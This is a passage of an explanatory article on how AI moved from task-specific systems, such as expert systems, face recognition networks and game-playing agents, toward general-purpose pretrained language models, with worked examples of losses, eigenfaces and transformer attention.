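# From task-specific to general-purpose AI models: how one model came to converse, search, write code and handle images

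## What makes a model task-specific or general-purpose

A task-specific model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model built for one job, such as deciding whether two photographs show the same person. A general-purpose model can do many jobs, such as answering questions, translating letters, writing computer programs and describing pictures. Until the late 2010s, developers normally built a separate model for each task. Since then, they have trained large models on very broad data and used each one for work that once needed many models. The boundary between the two types is not always clear, and specialists disagree about how to classify some well-known models.

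### Basic terms

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Once these are set, the function turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a name or another sentence.

Training sets the model's parameters. A program runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one (the loss), and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this over millions or billions of examples.

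In labelled data, a person has attached the desired output to each example, for instance by writing a name under a face. Labelling is expensive, and *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) describes that expense as a practical limit on what developers gain from pretraining on labelled examples. Self-supervised training avoids this expense by hiding part of the data and using the hidden part as the desired output. In the paper's example, the model has to predict the missing word in "I like ___ sprouts".

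Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token it knows. The loss at that position is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually appears there. If that token is "Brussels" and the model gave it a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69. If the probability was 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Training lowers the average loss over a very large body of text.

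The first and largest stage of training a general-purpose model is pretraining, which uses broad data without task labels. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as X-ray images, and changes the parameters again. Post-training includes fine-tuning and everything else done after pretraining.

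A prompt is the input that a user gives to a trained model, such as a question, an instruction, a few worked examples or a picture. It does not change the model's parameters. When a model performs a task from the prompt alone, researchers call this in-context learning.

People usually use a model through a system, which is a product that contains one or more models. Bengio and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's model GPT-5 and ChatGPT, the system built around it, which adds a chat interface, web access and content processing. A system can do things that its model cannot. A search tool may supply a fact missing from the training data, and a filter may block an answer that the model has already produced.

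### What a task is

A task has an input, a set of permitted outputs and a measure of success. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) describes task-specific systems in similar terms. The training data pair each input with a "ground truth" output, and developers want the system to reproduce the ground truth, including for new inputs. To test the model, developers hold back some of the labelled examples from training, run the model on them and count the errors.

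Face verification is a tightly specified task. The system takes two photographs and outputs "same" or "different". Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) explain in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* that a modern system converts each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers of fixed length, then computes how similar the two lists are and compares the result with a threshold. The system makes a false match when it accepts two different people as the same person, and a false non-match when it rejects two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so an error rate means little without the threshold used. *Position* (2026), a paper about age-estimation software, reports that the best face recognition systems wrongly reject fewer than 1% of same-person pairs at a threshold that wrongly accepts 0.01% of different-person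 pairs.

Even the kind of photograph is part of how a task is defined. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an ongoing test of identity verification, and its *Face Technology Evaluations* lists that test separately from those for other kinds of image analysis. Rankings in the test differ by type of photograph. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that one new algorithm placed fourth on mugshots and fifth on border photographs.

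The task of answering any typed request has no such specification. The input may be a tax question, a poem or a broken program. Almost any text is a permitted output, and whether an answer is good depends on the request. Wang and colleagues point out that evaluators therefore have no single target, and instead use sets of sample questions meant to represent broad abilities.

A general-purpose model can still do face verification as one of many tasks. Öztürk and colleagues gave nine openly available models two photographs and a typed instruction to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely it was that both showed the same person, and to output only the number. Eight of the nine were not designed specifically for faces. The researchers compared the models by equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. Guessing would give 50%.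 On the IJB-C benchmark, the best of the eight reached 8.54%, and the weakest with usable scores reached 33.69%. These were small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show what the largest models of 2026 can do.

A purpose-built verification network can output only a similarity score, but a general-purpose model may output something else even when the prompt requests a score. The general-purpose models sometimes gave no valid score, and the researchers could use between 7,200 and 9,990 of each model's 10,000 comparisons. They dropped one other model from the analysis because it produced only two distinct scores for all the pairs.

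### Three meanings of "one model"

Claims that one model does many tasks can describe quite different arrangements.

In the oldest arrangement, developers pretrain a network once, copy it for each task and fine-tune each copy. Ten tasks then need ten sets of parameters, all derived from the same pretrained network. BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018, was widely used this way. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2021 that almost all of the best language-processing models were adaptations of BERT or of a handful of similar networks. The ninth model in the face study, FaceLLM-8B, was also fine-tuned, in its case for face analysis. Its equal error rate on IJB-C was 5.13%, compared with 8.54% for the best model without such training, but the two come from different model families, and fine-tuning may not explain the whole gap.

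A stronger claim is that a single network does all the tasks with the same parameters, and the prompt determines whether it translates a letter or summarises a contract. GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, made this idea widely known. Bommasani and colleagues report that describing a task in ordinary language was enough to adapt the model to it, and that its developers had neither trained for this ability nor expected it.

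The phrase can also refer to a product. According to Bengio and colleagues, ChatGPT combines several models of different sizes. In such products, software called a router may decide which model answers a request. The user sees one text box whether the product contains one model or several. In *The myth of the monolith*, an analysis for the Brookings Institution, Kerry and Mishra (2025) describe businesses that use a text-generating model as the front end while specialised models do much of the work behind it. They also find the opposite trend, with customer-service chatbots now using generative models for classification and retrieval, which once needed separate models. A product's range of abilities is therefore weak evidence of the range of any single model inside it.

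These arrangements differ in whether the same parameters perform different tasks. Fine-tuned copies use different parameters for each task, while a prompted network uses the same ones for all of them. A product could do either, depending on how it routes requests, which companies do not always disclose. Developers can also combine these arrangements by having a router send a request to a fine-tuned copy, which then follows a prompt.

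### Two definitions

Bengio and colleagues define general-purpose AI as models or systems that can perform a variety of tasks, rather than ones specialised for a single function or domain. The definition depends only on what a model can do, regardless of how it was trained.

Bommasani and colleagues coined a different term, "foundation model", for a model trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision at scale, that developers can adapt to a wide range of later tasks. This definition includes a condition on training but requires only that the model be adaptable, so a network that is of little use until someone fine-tunes it still qualifies. They rejected the name "general-purpose model" because it hid the fact that these models are unfinished. That description was fair for BERT but is less accurate for a model that can answer a typed request without further adaptation.

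The two approaches part company over the fine-tuned copy. Bommasani and colleagues speak of building "task-specific models" on top of a foundation model, which would make FaceLLM-8B task-specific. In the earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a general-purpose model that someone has adapted to a narrower set of tasks still counts as general-purpose. Wang and colleagues take the same line, on the ground that fine-tuning modifies a working model whose internal representation still supports many tasks. One usage classifies the copy by its present job and the other by its origin. Origin is the more useful guide to what else the copy might be able to do, while the present job determines how to test it. (Legal definitions, such as the one in the European Union's AI Act, make further choices of their own.)

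### The disagreement over AlphaFold

AlphaFold, a family of models from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. AlphaFold 3 also predicts the structure of other biological molecules. Bengio and colleagues list AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose AI, in the same table as GPT-5, but Kerry and Mishra use AlphaFold as their example of narrow AI.

Bengio and colleagues count the uses people can find for the model. They reason that a model trained to predict protein structure can also be used to predict how proteins interact, find the sites where small molecules bind, and design cyclic peptides, which are short ring-shaped chains of amino acids. Kerry and Mishra look at what the developers set out to build and what data they used. They describe narrow AI as purpose-built for a defined set of tasks, and general-purpose AI as learning from broad datasets and giving flexible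 outputs. By their criteria, AlphaFold is narrow even if biologists find many uses for it.

Some of the disagreement may be about different versions of AlphaFold. Kerry and Mishra write of "AlphaFold for protein folding" and give no version number. The compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a 2023 classification by Morris and colleagues that similarly puts protein structure prediction under narrow capabilities. It cites the 2021 version of AlphaFold there, which had not yet been extended to other classes of molecule.

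The 2026 report's definition also weakens the case for calling AlphaFold 3 general-purpose, because it contrasts general-purpose AI with models specialised for one domain, and structural biology looks very much like one domain. The 2025 edition explicitly included models that perform a wide range of "sufficiently distinct" tasks within a single field. AlphaFold 3 has a reasonable claim under that clause, but the claim depends on how distinct the tasks must be. A pharmacologist would treat finding a binding site and predicting how two proteins fit together as separate problems. AlphaFold cannot do unrelated tasks such as summarising a letter, so someone choosing between it and ChatGPT would group both problems together as questions about molecules.

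The definition of a foundation model doesn't settle the question either. AlphaFold 3 is adaptable, but it is unclear whether training data from one science count as "broad", because Bommasani and colleagues set no threshold.

### Degrees of generality

Counting tasks doesn't settle whether a model is task-specific or general-purpose, because the count depends on how broadly each task is defined. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) illustrates this with a language model that translates messages on a social media platform. The model does only one thing if its use is defined as "predicting the next token". It looks very general if its use is defined as "social media", but by that definition so does the encryption software that protects the same messages.

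A better measure is how much work it takes to switch a model to a new task. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes a narrow system as one that people generally have to reprogram or reconfigure after even a small change of context or specification. Someone who wants a face verification network to read number plates must collect new labelled data and train it again. BERT needs fine-tuning for a new language task, while GPT-3 may need only a new sentence in the prompt. AlphaFold 3 falls somewhere in between, because it can take on new problems about molecules but nothing else. On this view, generality is a matter of degree. *Defining AI Agents* describes a proposal by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) to grade it in five levels, instead of the two categories, "narrow" and "general", that Morris and colleagues had offered. Being easy to switch to a new task doesn't make a model good at it. General-purpose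 models needed only one typed instruction to compare faces, but several of them did it badly.

The quality of performance required is also the main difference between general-purpose AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI). Bengio and colleagues define AGI as hypothetical AI that would do at least as well as people on all or nearly all cognitive tasks. A general-purpose model only has to perform a wide variety of tasks, so one that writes mediocre verse, passable code and serviceable summaries qualifies. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* accordingly counted several existing models as general-purpose while describing AGI as a potential future technology.

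*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces the ambition to build general-purpose AI partly to the General Problem Solver of 1959, a program meant to solve a range of problems with one method. The project failed, and for decades afterwards the AI in practical use was narrow.

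## The 1980s to 2017: a separate system for each task

In the early 1980s, the most visible kind of narrow AI was the expert system, a program that applies rules based on a human specialist's knowledge. People interviewed the specialist and wrote the rules by hand, rather than having the program learn from examples. Machine repair was an attractive use because companies had few experienced troubleshooters and lost money while a machine stood idle.

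### Rules for repairing locomotives

General Electric built an expert system called DELTA (Diesel Electric Locomotive Troubleshooting Aid) for railway repair shops. Piero Bonissone and Harold Johnson, who worked on DELTA, describe it in Denver Research Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Maintenance*, the proceedings of an October 1983 workshop. The system had about 530 rules, which covered part of what one senior field service engineer knew. Roughly 330 dealt with diagnosis and repair, and the other 200 ran a help system that could show a mechanic drawings and video pictures of parts. A first prototype went to General Electric's locomotive division for field trials in July 1983.

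DELTA kept its knowledge separate from the inference engine, the program that used it. The knowledge consisted of rules and of facts about the locomotive in the shop. Each rule had one or more conditions and a conclusion. The inference engine applied the rules to the facts and acted on a rule's conclusion only when all its conditions held.

The program could work through the rules in two directions. In backward chaining, it started from a suspected fault and looked for a rule with that fault as its conclusion. It then tried to establish each of the rule's conditions, using other rules if it had any and the mechanic's answers if it did not. In forward chaining, it started from a newly recorded fact and looked for rules with that fact among their conditions.

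Each conclusion had a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

Three rules from the paper's appendix show how the parts worked together. If the crew's report makes a fuel fault plausible, the program tests the hypothesis "the fuel system is faulty".

1. The program finds no such fact on record and searches for a rule with that conclusion. It finds rule 760.
2. Rule 760 has four conditions. The diesel engine must be idling, the fuel pressure must be below normal (less than 38 pounds per square inch), the mechanic must have read the pressure from the locomotive's own gauge, and that gauge must be accurate. If no other rule settles the first three, the program puts them to the mechanic as questions.
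3. Rule 1270 can settle the fourth. The program tells the mechanic to attach a test gauge known to be good, and then asks whether the two gauges agree. If they do, it records that the locomotive's gauge is accurate, with a certainty of 1.
4. All four conditions of rule 760 now hold, and the program records a faulty fuel system, again with a certainty of 1.
5. This new fact starts forward chaining. Rule 1460 applies whenever the fuel system is faulty. It gives "fuel problem solved" a certainty of −1 and starts a backward search for the component at fault.

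If the two gauges disagree, rule 1270 cannot establish that the locomotive's gauge is accurate, so rule 760 does not apply. An experienced engineer knows that a low reading may come from a bad gauge, but DELTA's developers had to write this as a separate rule.

The certainties in this example are all 1 or −1, but real evidence is often weaker. Bonissone and Johnson suggested giving a set of conditions the certainty of its weakest member. If one condition had a certainty of 0.9 and another 0.4, the set would get 0.4.

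### Reusing the engine but not the knowledge

Westinghouse took a similar approach to power stations. In 1981 one of its managers asked Mark Fox, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, whether an expert system could detect developing faults in turbines and generators early enough to prevent a breakdown. Fox's program, PDS (Process Diagnosis System), went into service in March 1985. It monitored seven generators for one customer from a centre in Orlando, Florida, mainly to find cracks in the copper strands of their windings.

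One machine could have more than 1,000 sensors, and the sensors failed more often than the machine did. Under the weakest-member method, if PDS gave a broken sensor a certainty of zero, every rule that depended on that sensor also dropped to zero, however strong the other evidence was. Fox therefore added rules that changed other rules by reducing the weight of any sensor PDS had found to be failing. By 2015 PDS could produce more than 16,000 different outputs, and 60% of them were about faulty sensors.

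PDS lasted far longer than most software of its time. By the end of the 1980s, it had more than 10,000 rules for generators, steam turbines and steam chemistry. Siemens bought the business in 1998 and extended the program to gas turbines. By 2015, PDS was monitoring over 1,200 turbines and generators.

The same inference engine could serve all these machines because nothing in it was specific to generators or boilers. Programmers rewrote it at least five times, but for new computers and heavier workloads. DELTA's engine was also reusable, since it ran both the repair rules and the help system.

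The knowledge was much harder to reuse. A chemist wrote the steam chemistry rules, which were no use for finding a cracked winding. Different boiler designs needed different rules. Even when Siemens connected one more gas turbine, engineers had to adjust the rules to that turbine's sensors and modifications, or PDS would raise false alarms and miss real faults. They later grouped the rules by component so that they could assemble a set for each turbine from existing groups. That saved work within one family of machines, but a railway would still have needed its own specialists to write new rules.

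### Two attempts at a general system

The General Problem Solver, the 1959 program mentioned above, had a general method but very little knowledge. A user described a problem as a starting state, a goal and a set of permitted operations. The program compared the current state with the goal and looked for an operation that would reduce the difference. This worked for puzzles, but a person had to translate each new problem into that form. Translating the problem of a faulty locomotive would have required most of the knowledge in DELTA's rules. The search also grew very quickly. With ten possible operations at each step, there are ten billion sequences of ten steps.

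The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 because he thought that expert systems failed outside their specialities for lack of common sense. His team set out to write down everyday knowledge in formal logic, for example that a person cannot be in two places at once, so that many programs could share it. The team and its successors entered millions of such statements over several decades. Cyc found some commercial uses, but it did not become the common foundation that Lenat had wanted. Trained people had to write most of the statements, everyday knowledge has no obvious end, and much of what people know, such as what a friend's face looks like, is very hard to put into logic.

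### Learning to recognise faces

Face recognition had the same difficulty with hand-made descriptions. In 1991 most programs located the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the head and measured the distances between them. In *Eigenfaces for Recognition*, Turk and Pentland (1991) argued that these programs were often fragile and worked poorly across different views, and proposed calculating the useful features from a collection of photographs instead.

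Their method treats a photograph as a list of brightness values, one for each pixel, so an image of 256 by 256 pixels becomes a list of 65,536 numbers. The program averages the training faces and subtracts this mean face from each photograph. A standard statistical technique, principal component analysis, then finds the patterns that account for most of the remaining variation. Each pattern is the size of a photograph and looks like a ghostly face. The patterns are called eigenfaces, after the eigenvectors of linear algebra.

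To describe a new photograph, Γ, the program calculates one weight for each eigenface:

*w*ₖ = *u*ₖᵀ(Γ − Ψ)

Here *u*ₖ is the *k*th eigenface. The formula multiplies each pixel's difference from the mean face by the matching pixel of the eigenface and adds up the results. In a two-pixel example, the mean face is (100, 100), the eigenface is (0.6, 0.8) and the new photograph is (110, 95). The differences are 10 and −5, so the weight is 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × (−5) = 2.

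With seven eigenfaces, seven weights replace thousands of pixel values. The program compares these weights with those stored for each known person and chooses the nearest match, or labels the face "unknown" if even the nearest is too far away. It also checks how well the eigenfaces can rebuild the photograph, because a picture of a chair might happen to have the same weights as somebody's face. In that case, the rebuilt image would look nothing like a chair.

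Turk and Pentland tested the method on more than 2,500 images of 16 people. They trained it on one image of each person, all taken under the same conditions. The program identified about 96% of images correctly when the lighting changed, 85% when the head was tilted and 64% when the size of the head changed. With a stricter threshold, the program made no errors but rejected 19%, 39% and 60% of the images, respectively, as unknown.

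The method compared photographs pixel by pixel, so an eye had to appear in about the same place each time. This is why accuracy dropped when head size changed, and why the method depended on careful preparation. Turk and Pentland's live version found the head with hand-written rules, one of which assumed that a small moving blob above a larger one was a head above a body.

By 2014 researchers had a much stronger way to learn features. A deep neural network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which calculates new numbers from those of the layer before. Training adjusts all the layers together, so the network can build complex features out of simple ones. Taigman, Yang and colleagues, in *DeepFace*, applied this to face verification at Facebook. Their system followed the usual four stages:

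- **Detect.** The software finds a face in the photograph.
- **Align.** It locates 67 points on the face, fits them to a three-dimensional model of an average head and uses the model to turn the face towards the camera.
- **Represent.** A nine-layer network with more than 120 million parameters converts the aligned face into an embedding.
- **Classify.** A simpler calculation compares the embeddings of two photographs.

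The researchers trained the network to name the person in each of 4.4 million labelled photographs of 4,030 Facebook users. They then discarded the final layer, which produced the names, and used the output of the layer before it to describe faces the network had never seen. They tested the network on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of news and web photographs of celebrities.

DeepFace combined eight networks and judged 97.35% of the pairs in that test correctly. People shown the same faces, cropped, scored 97.53%, and the best earlier system scored 96.33%. A single network reached 97.00% with some training on labelled pairs from the test collection, and 95.92% without that training.

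The system was much less accurate without learned features, scoring 91.4% when the researchers replaced the network with a simple hand-designed description of the aligned faces. Without the hand-built alignment stage, the network scored only 87.9%. When trained on a tenth of the photographs, it misidentified 20.7% of new photographs of the people it had trained on, compared with 8.7% with the full set. DeepFace had replaced the most laborious hand-made part of the system, but it still needed millions of labels and an alignment method useful only for faces.

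### One learning method, many trained networks

DeepFace could only compare faces, but researchers could use the same method to train similar networks to recognise speech or classify objects by changing the training examples and the final layer. Game-playing systems are the clearest example of a general learning method producing task-specific models.

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to play seven video games from the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s and 1980s. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards instead of from labelled examples. The network received the last four screen images and estimated, for each available move, how much reward would follow. During training, the program compared each estimate with a target:

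target = *r* + *γ* × (best estimate for the next screen)

The reward *r* is the change in score, and *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If a move earns 1 point, *γ* is 0.9 and the highest estimate for the next screen is 5, the target is 5.5. If the network had estimated 4, training would adjust its parameters to raise that estimate.

The researchers used the same network design and settings for every game. To make the same settings work across very different scoring scales, they counted every gain in score as 1 and every loss as −1. As a result, the network could no longer distinguish a large gain from a small one. Even so, the method did better than all earlier learning methods on six of the seven games and beat an expert human player on three.

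These games shared a network design and training procedure, but a network trained on one game could not play another well (*Learning to Play*, 2026). For *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), researchers also trained a separate network for each game, which took about a week per game on one graphics processor.

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, followed the same pattern with board games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it only the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) or Go. It started with random moves and improved by playing against itself. Its network looked at a position and produced two things: a probability for each move, **p**, and a prediction of the result, *v*. Training reduced this loss:

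*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term compares the prediction with the actual result *z*, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The second compares the network's move probabilities with **π**, the better probabilities that AlphaZero obtained by searching ahead. The third discourages very large parameters *θ*.

Nothing in this formula refers to chess, and the researchers used almost identical settings for the three games. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero lost no games to Stockfish, a champion chess program, and eight to Elmo, a champion shogi program. It also won 60 of 100 games of Go against an earlier DeepMind program.

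Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, starting from random parameters every time. The chess network had learned nothing about Go and could not have taken a Go board as input, because the researchers encoded each game's positions and moves differently. They accurately called AlphaZero a general-purpose algorithm, but each network it produced was task-specific.

This was still a great improvement on expert systems. With DELTA and PDS, people could reuse only the inference engine for a new problem and had to write the knowledge again. With deep learning, the training program could acquire the knowledge automatically, but it needed either enough labelled data or a game it could play millions of times, and few practical tasks came with either.

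### Image features that transferred to new tasks

A less demanding approach was to reuse part of a network that somebody had already trained. Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues tried this with OverFeat, a publicly available network, in *CNN Features off-the-shelf* (2014). Its developers had trained OverFeat on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to recognise 1,000 kinds of object. Razavian and colleagues left its parameters unchanged and ran new photographs through it. For each new task, they trained a simple classifier on 4,096 numbers from one of the network's last layers.

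They also tried a second version, which added cropped and rotated copies of the training photographs and rescaled the 4,096 numbers. The table compares both versions with the best of the hand-designed methods the researchers listed. The figures are accuracy in per cent, except for everyday objects, where they are mean average precision, which measures how well a program ranks the right images above the wrong ones.

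| New task | Best hand-designed method | OverFeat features | OverFeat features, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (20 classes) | 71.1 | 73.9 | 77.2 |
| Indoor scenes (67 classes) | 64.0 | 58.4 | 69.0 |
| Bird species (200 classes) | 56.8 | 53.3 | 61.8 |
| Flowers (102 classes) | 80.7 | 74.7 | 86.8 |

The everyday objects were an easy case, because ImageNet contained most of them. On the other three tasks, the plain features did worse than the best specialised method. The second version beat that method, using a simple classifier on features from a network trained to recognise other things. The specialised methods had taken a lot of work. The one for indoor scenes needed weeks to select and train its detectors, and the one for birds used extra labels that marked the parts of each bird.

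Further training on the new task usually helped. Razavian and colleagues cite an experiment by other researchers in which unchanged network features scored 46.2 at locating objects in photographs. Fine-tuning raised the score to 53.1.

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues investigated which parts of a network could be reused. They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. Then they copied the first few layers of the A network, kept their parameters fixed, and trained the remaining layers on B. If the new network did as well as one trained entirely on B, the copied layers must have been useful for both halves.

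The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. These layers respond to edges and patches of colour, which appear in photographs of almost anything. The third layer transferred slightly less well, and performance fell further when the researchers copied the fourth to seventh layers.

Yosinski and colleagues tested whether performance fell because the later layers were too specialised or because the network had been cut in two. They froze the first layers of the network trained on task B and retrained the rest on the same task. Performance still fell when they cut through the middle, because features in neighbouring layers had come to depend on each other and retraining only the upper layers did not restore that link. Specialisation was the main cause only in the sixth and seventh layers. Features also transferred less well between unlike subjects, such as man-made and natural objects.

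When the researchers let the copied layers continue to learn, the networks did better than ones trained on B from the start, by 1.6% on average, even though B had about 645,000 photographs. Longer training could not explain the gain, because networks trained only on B for equally long did not improve. Until then, people had copied layers mainly to make up for a shortage of labelled examples. This result suggested that earlier training on something else could help even when examples were plentiful.

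Both studies dealt only with photographs and relied on ImageNet's 1.2 million hand-labelled images. They showed that one large round of training could serve many image tasks, but each task still needed its own classifier or fine-tuned copy of the model.

### Training one network on several tasks

Using a single set of parameters for every task would avoid the need for copies, but two problems make this difficult. Both arise because training for one task changes parameters that another task also uses.

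Training one model on two tasks can make it worse at both than separate models would be. Researchers call this interference. Suppose a model has one parameter, *w*, and its loss is (*w* − 1)² on task A and (*w* + 1)² on task B. The best value is *w* = 1 for task A and *w* = −1 for task B. If the model is trained on both tasks with equal weight, it settles on *w* = 0, with a loss of 1 on each task, while two separate models could each reach a loss of 0.

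If the program trains the model on A first and then on B alone, *w* moves to 1 and then to −1. During the training on B, the loss on A rises from 0 to 4, because the training data no longer includes examples from task A to push *w* back toward 1. This is called catastrophic forgetting. The model loses an ability because later training overwrites the parameters that ability depends on.

Real networks have millions of parameters, so there may be a setting that suits both tasks, and related tasks can help each other. Mixing old and new examples throughout training also reduces forgetting. Similarly, within a single game, Mnih and colleagues' program stored past moves and trained on a random sample of them, partly because a network that learned only from its latest moves could get stuck or become unstable. Freezing the old parameters, as Yosinski and colleagues did, prevents forgetting completely,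 but the frozen layers can't adapt to the new task. Separate networks avoid both problems, which helps to explain why developers kept using them.

*One Model To Learn Them All* (Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues, 2017) tested how seriously very different tasks interfere with each other. It trained one network, MultiModel, on eight tasks at once: recognising objects in ImageNet, captioning photographs, transcribing speech, parsing the grammar of English sentences, and four translation tasks. *Multipurpose Models* (Koch, 2023) cites MultiModel as an early example of a network that combines several tasks with several kinds of data.

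Small sub-networks converted images, sound and text into a common format, and a large shared body did most of the processing. A command such as "To-English" or "To-Parse-Tree" selected the kind of output. The shared body contained groups of small networks called experts, and a selector chose four from each group for each input.

To measure interference, Kaiser and colleagues compared the jointly trained MultiModel with versions each trained on one task. Joint training lowered ImageNet accuracy from 67% to 66% but raised per-token accuracy in English-to-German translation from 71% to 72%. Tasks with less data gained more. Speech recognition accuracy rose from 23% to 41%. Parsing accuracy rose from 97% to 98%, and the share of sentences parsed completely correctly rose from 11.7% to 14.5%.

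Training on parsing and ImageNet together also raised that share slightly, to 12.7%, although photographs seem to have nothing to do with grammar. Kaiser and colleagues suggested that the two tasks might share some basic calculations.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of joint training. The joint network had 240 experts in each group, while the single-task versions had 60, so some of the gain may have come from its extra capacity. Tasks in a larger network are also less likely to interfere with one another, because they compete less for the same parameters. Still, the results show that eight very different tasks could share one network without badly reducing performance on one another, at least when the network was large enough and trained on all of them at once.

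MultiModel was still well behind the best specialised models. On ImageNet, its first five guesses included the correct label for 86% of images, compared with 95% for the best model of the time. On English-to-French translation, it scored 30.5 on a measure of overlap with human translations, while the best system scored 40.5. Kaiser and colleagues had done little tuning and expected the gap to narrow. MultiModel's commands were also limited to the tasks in its training data. The network had learned what "To-English" meant from sentences paired with human translations, and a new kind of task would have needed its own labelled examples.

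## 2018 and 2019: pretraining on unlabelled text

In 2018 several research groups reduced the need for labelled examples by training language models on unlabelled books, news and Wikipedia articles, then adapting them to particular tasks with much smaller labelled sets. In early 2019 OpenAI presented a model that could translate and summarise text without any such adaptation, though badly. Most of these models used a new network design, the transformer.

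### The transformer

Researchers at Google developed the transformer for machine translation. At the time, most translation programs used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one token at a time and keep a running summary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) replaced the running summary with attention, a calculation that connects each token directly to the others.

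The network first turns every token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (512 of them in the basic version). Attention by itself ignores word order, so the network adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. From the result it calculates three more vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. It then compares queries with keys to work out how much of each value to use:

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*ₖ) *V*

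*Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and *d*ₖ is the length of a key. The product *QK*ᵀ gives one score for each pair of tokens. Dividing by √*d*ₖ stops the scores from becoming too large when the vectors are long. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the weights for each token add up to 1.

In a simplified example, the word "bank" in "the river bank" attends only to the two words before it. Each key has four numbers, and the query for "bank" scores 4 against the key for "river" and 0 against the key for "the". Dividing these scores by √4 gives 2 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. The new vector for "bank" is therefore 0.88 times the value of "river" plus 0.12 times the value of "the". Later layers can use this vector to treat "bank" as a riverside rather than a place that keeps money.

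The basic transformer does eight such calculations in parallel in each layer, then passes each token's vector through a small ordinary network. It has six layers in an encoder that reads the source sentence and six in a decoder that writes the translation.

The design suits graphics processors, which do thousands of calculations at once. A recurrent network cannot process the 500th token until it has finished the 499th, but a transformer layer processes all positions together. During training the whole text is available, so a decoder can predict every token in a single pass. A mask gives later tokens a weight of zero, which prevents the network from copying the answer. When the trained model writes new text, it still has to produce one token at a time. The drawback of the design is that the number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the text's length, so a text twice as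 long needs four times as many.

The larger version trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors. On English-to-German translation, it scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, more than 2 points above the best earlier system. Vaswani and colleagues also trained a transformer to parse English grammar. With about 40,000 labelled sentences and little tuning, it scored 91.3, while the best parser trained on the same data scored 91.7. As with AlphaZero, the method was general, but each task had its own separately trained network.

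The attention formula works on vectors, which need not represent words. A program can cut an image into patches or a recording into short slices, turn each piece into a vector and use the same layers. Vaswani and colleagues planned to try the transformer on images, audio and video. *Transformadores* (2023), an overview in Spanish, describes it as a general architecture that can combine different types of data.

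### Predicting the next word

The simplest self-supervised task for text is to predict each token from the ones before it. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, write the objective as:

*L* = Σᵢ log *P*(*u*ᵢ | *u*ᵢ₋ₖ, …, *u*ᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here *u*ᵢ is the token at position *i*, *k* is the number of earlier tokens the model can use, and Θ stands for the parameters. Training adjusts Θ to make *L* as large as possible, which is the same as minimizing the average of −ln *p* described earlier. If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, *L* is about −4.6, whereas it would be 0 if the model gave each token a probability of 1.

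This looks like a narrow task, but doing it well can call for many kinds of knowledge:

- "The keys to the old cabinet ___" is more likely to continue with "are" than "is", because the verb has to agree with "keys".
- "The capital of Norway is ___" calls for a fact.
- "The French word for 'bread' is ___" calls for a translation.
- "She had twelve eggs, used five and put back the other ___" calls for subtraction.
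- "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude. All in all, the evening was ___" calls for a judgement about the writer's opinion.

A model can reduce its loss without mastering any of these skills. In the fourth sentence, it could do fairly well by giving some probability to every small number. Learning to subtract would improve its predictions further, but only in the few sentences that require subtraction. The objective rewards such abilities but doesn't guarantee them, so researchers had to test which ones a model had acquired.

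### ELMo and ULMFiT

Many language programs of the time already used word vectors trained on unlabelled text, but each word had the same vector wherever it appeared. The vector for "play", for example, was close to those for "game" and "football", even in a sentence about the theatre. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, a method that computed each word's vector from the whole sentence. With ELMo, the nearest match to "play" in a sentence about Broadway was "play" in another sentence about the theatre.

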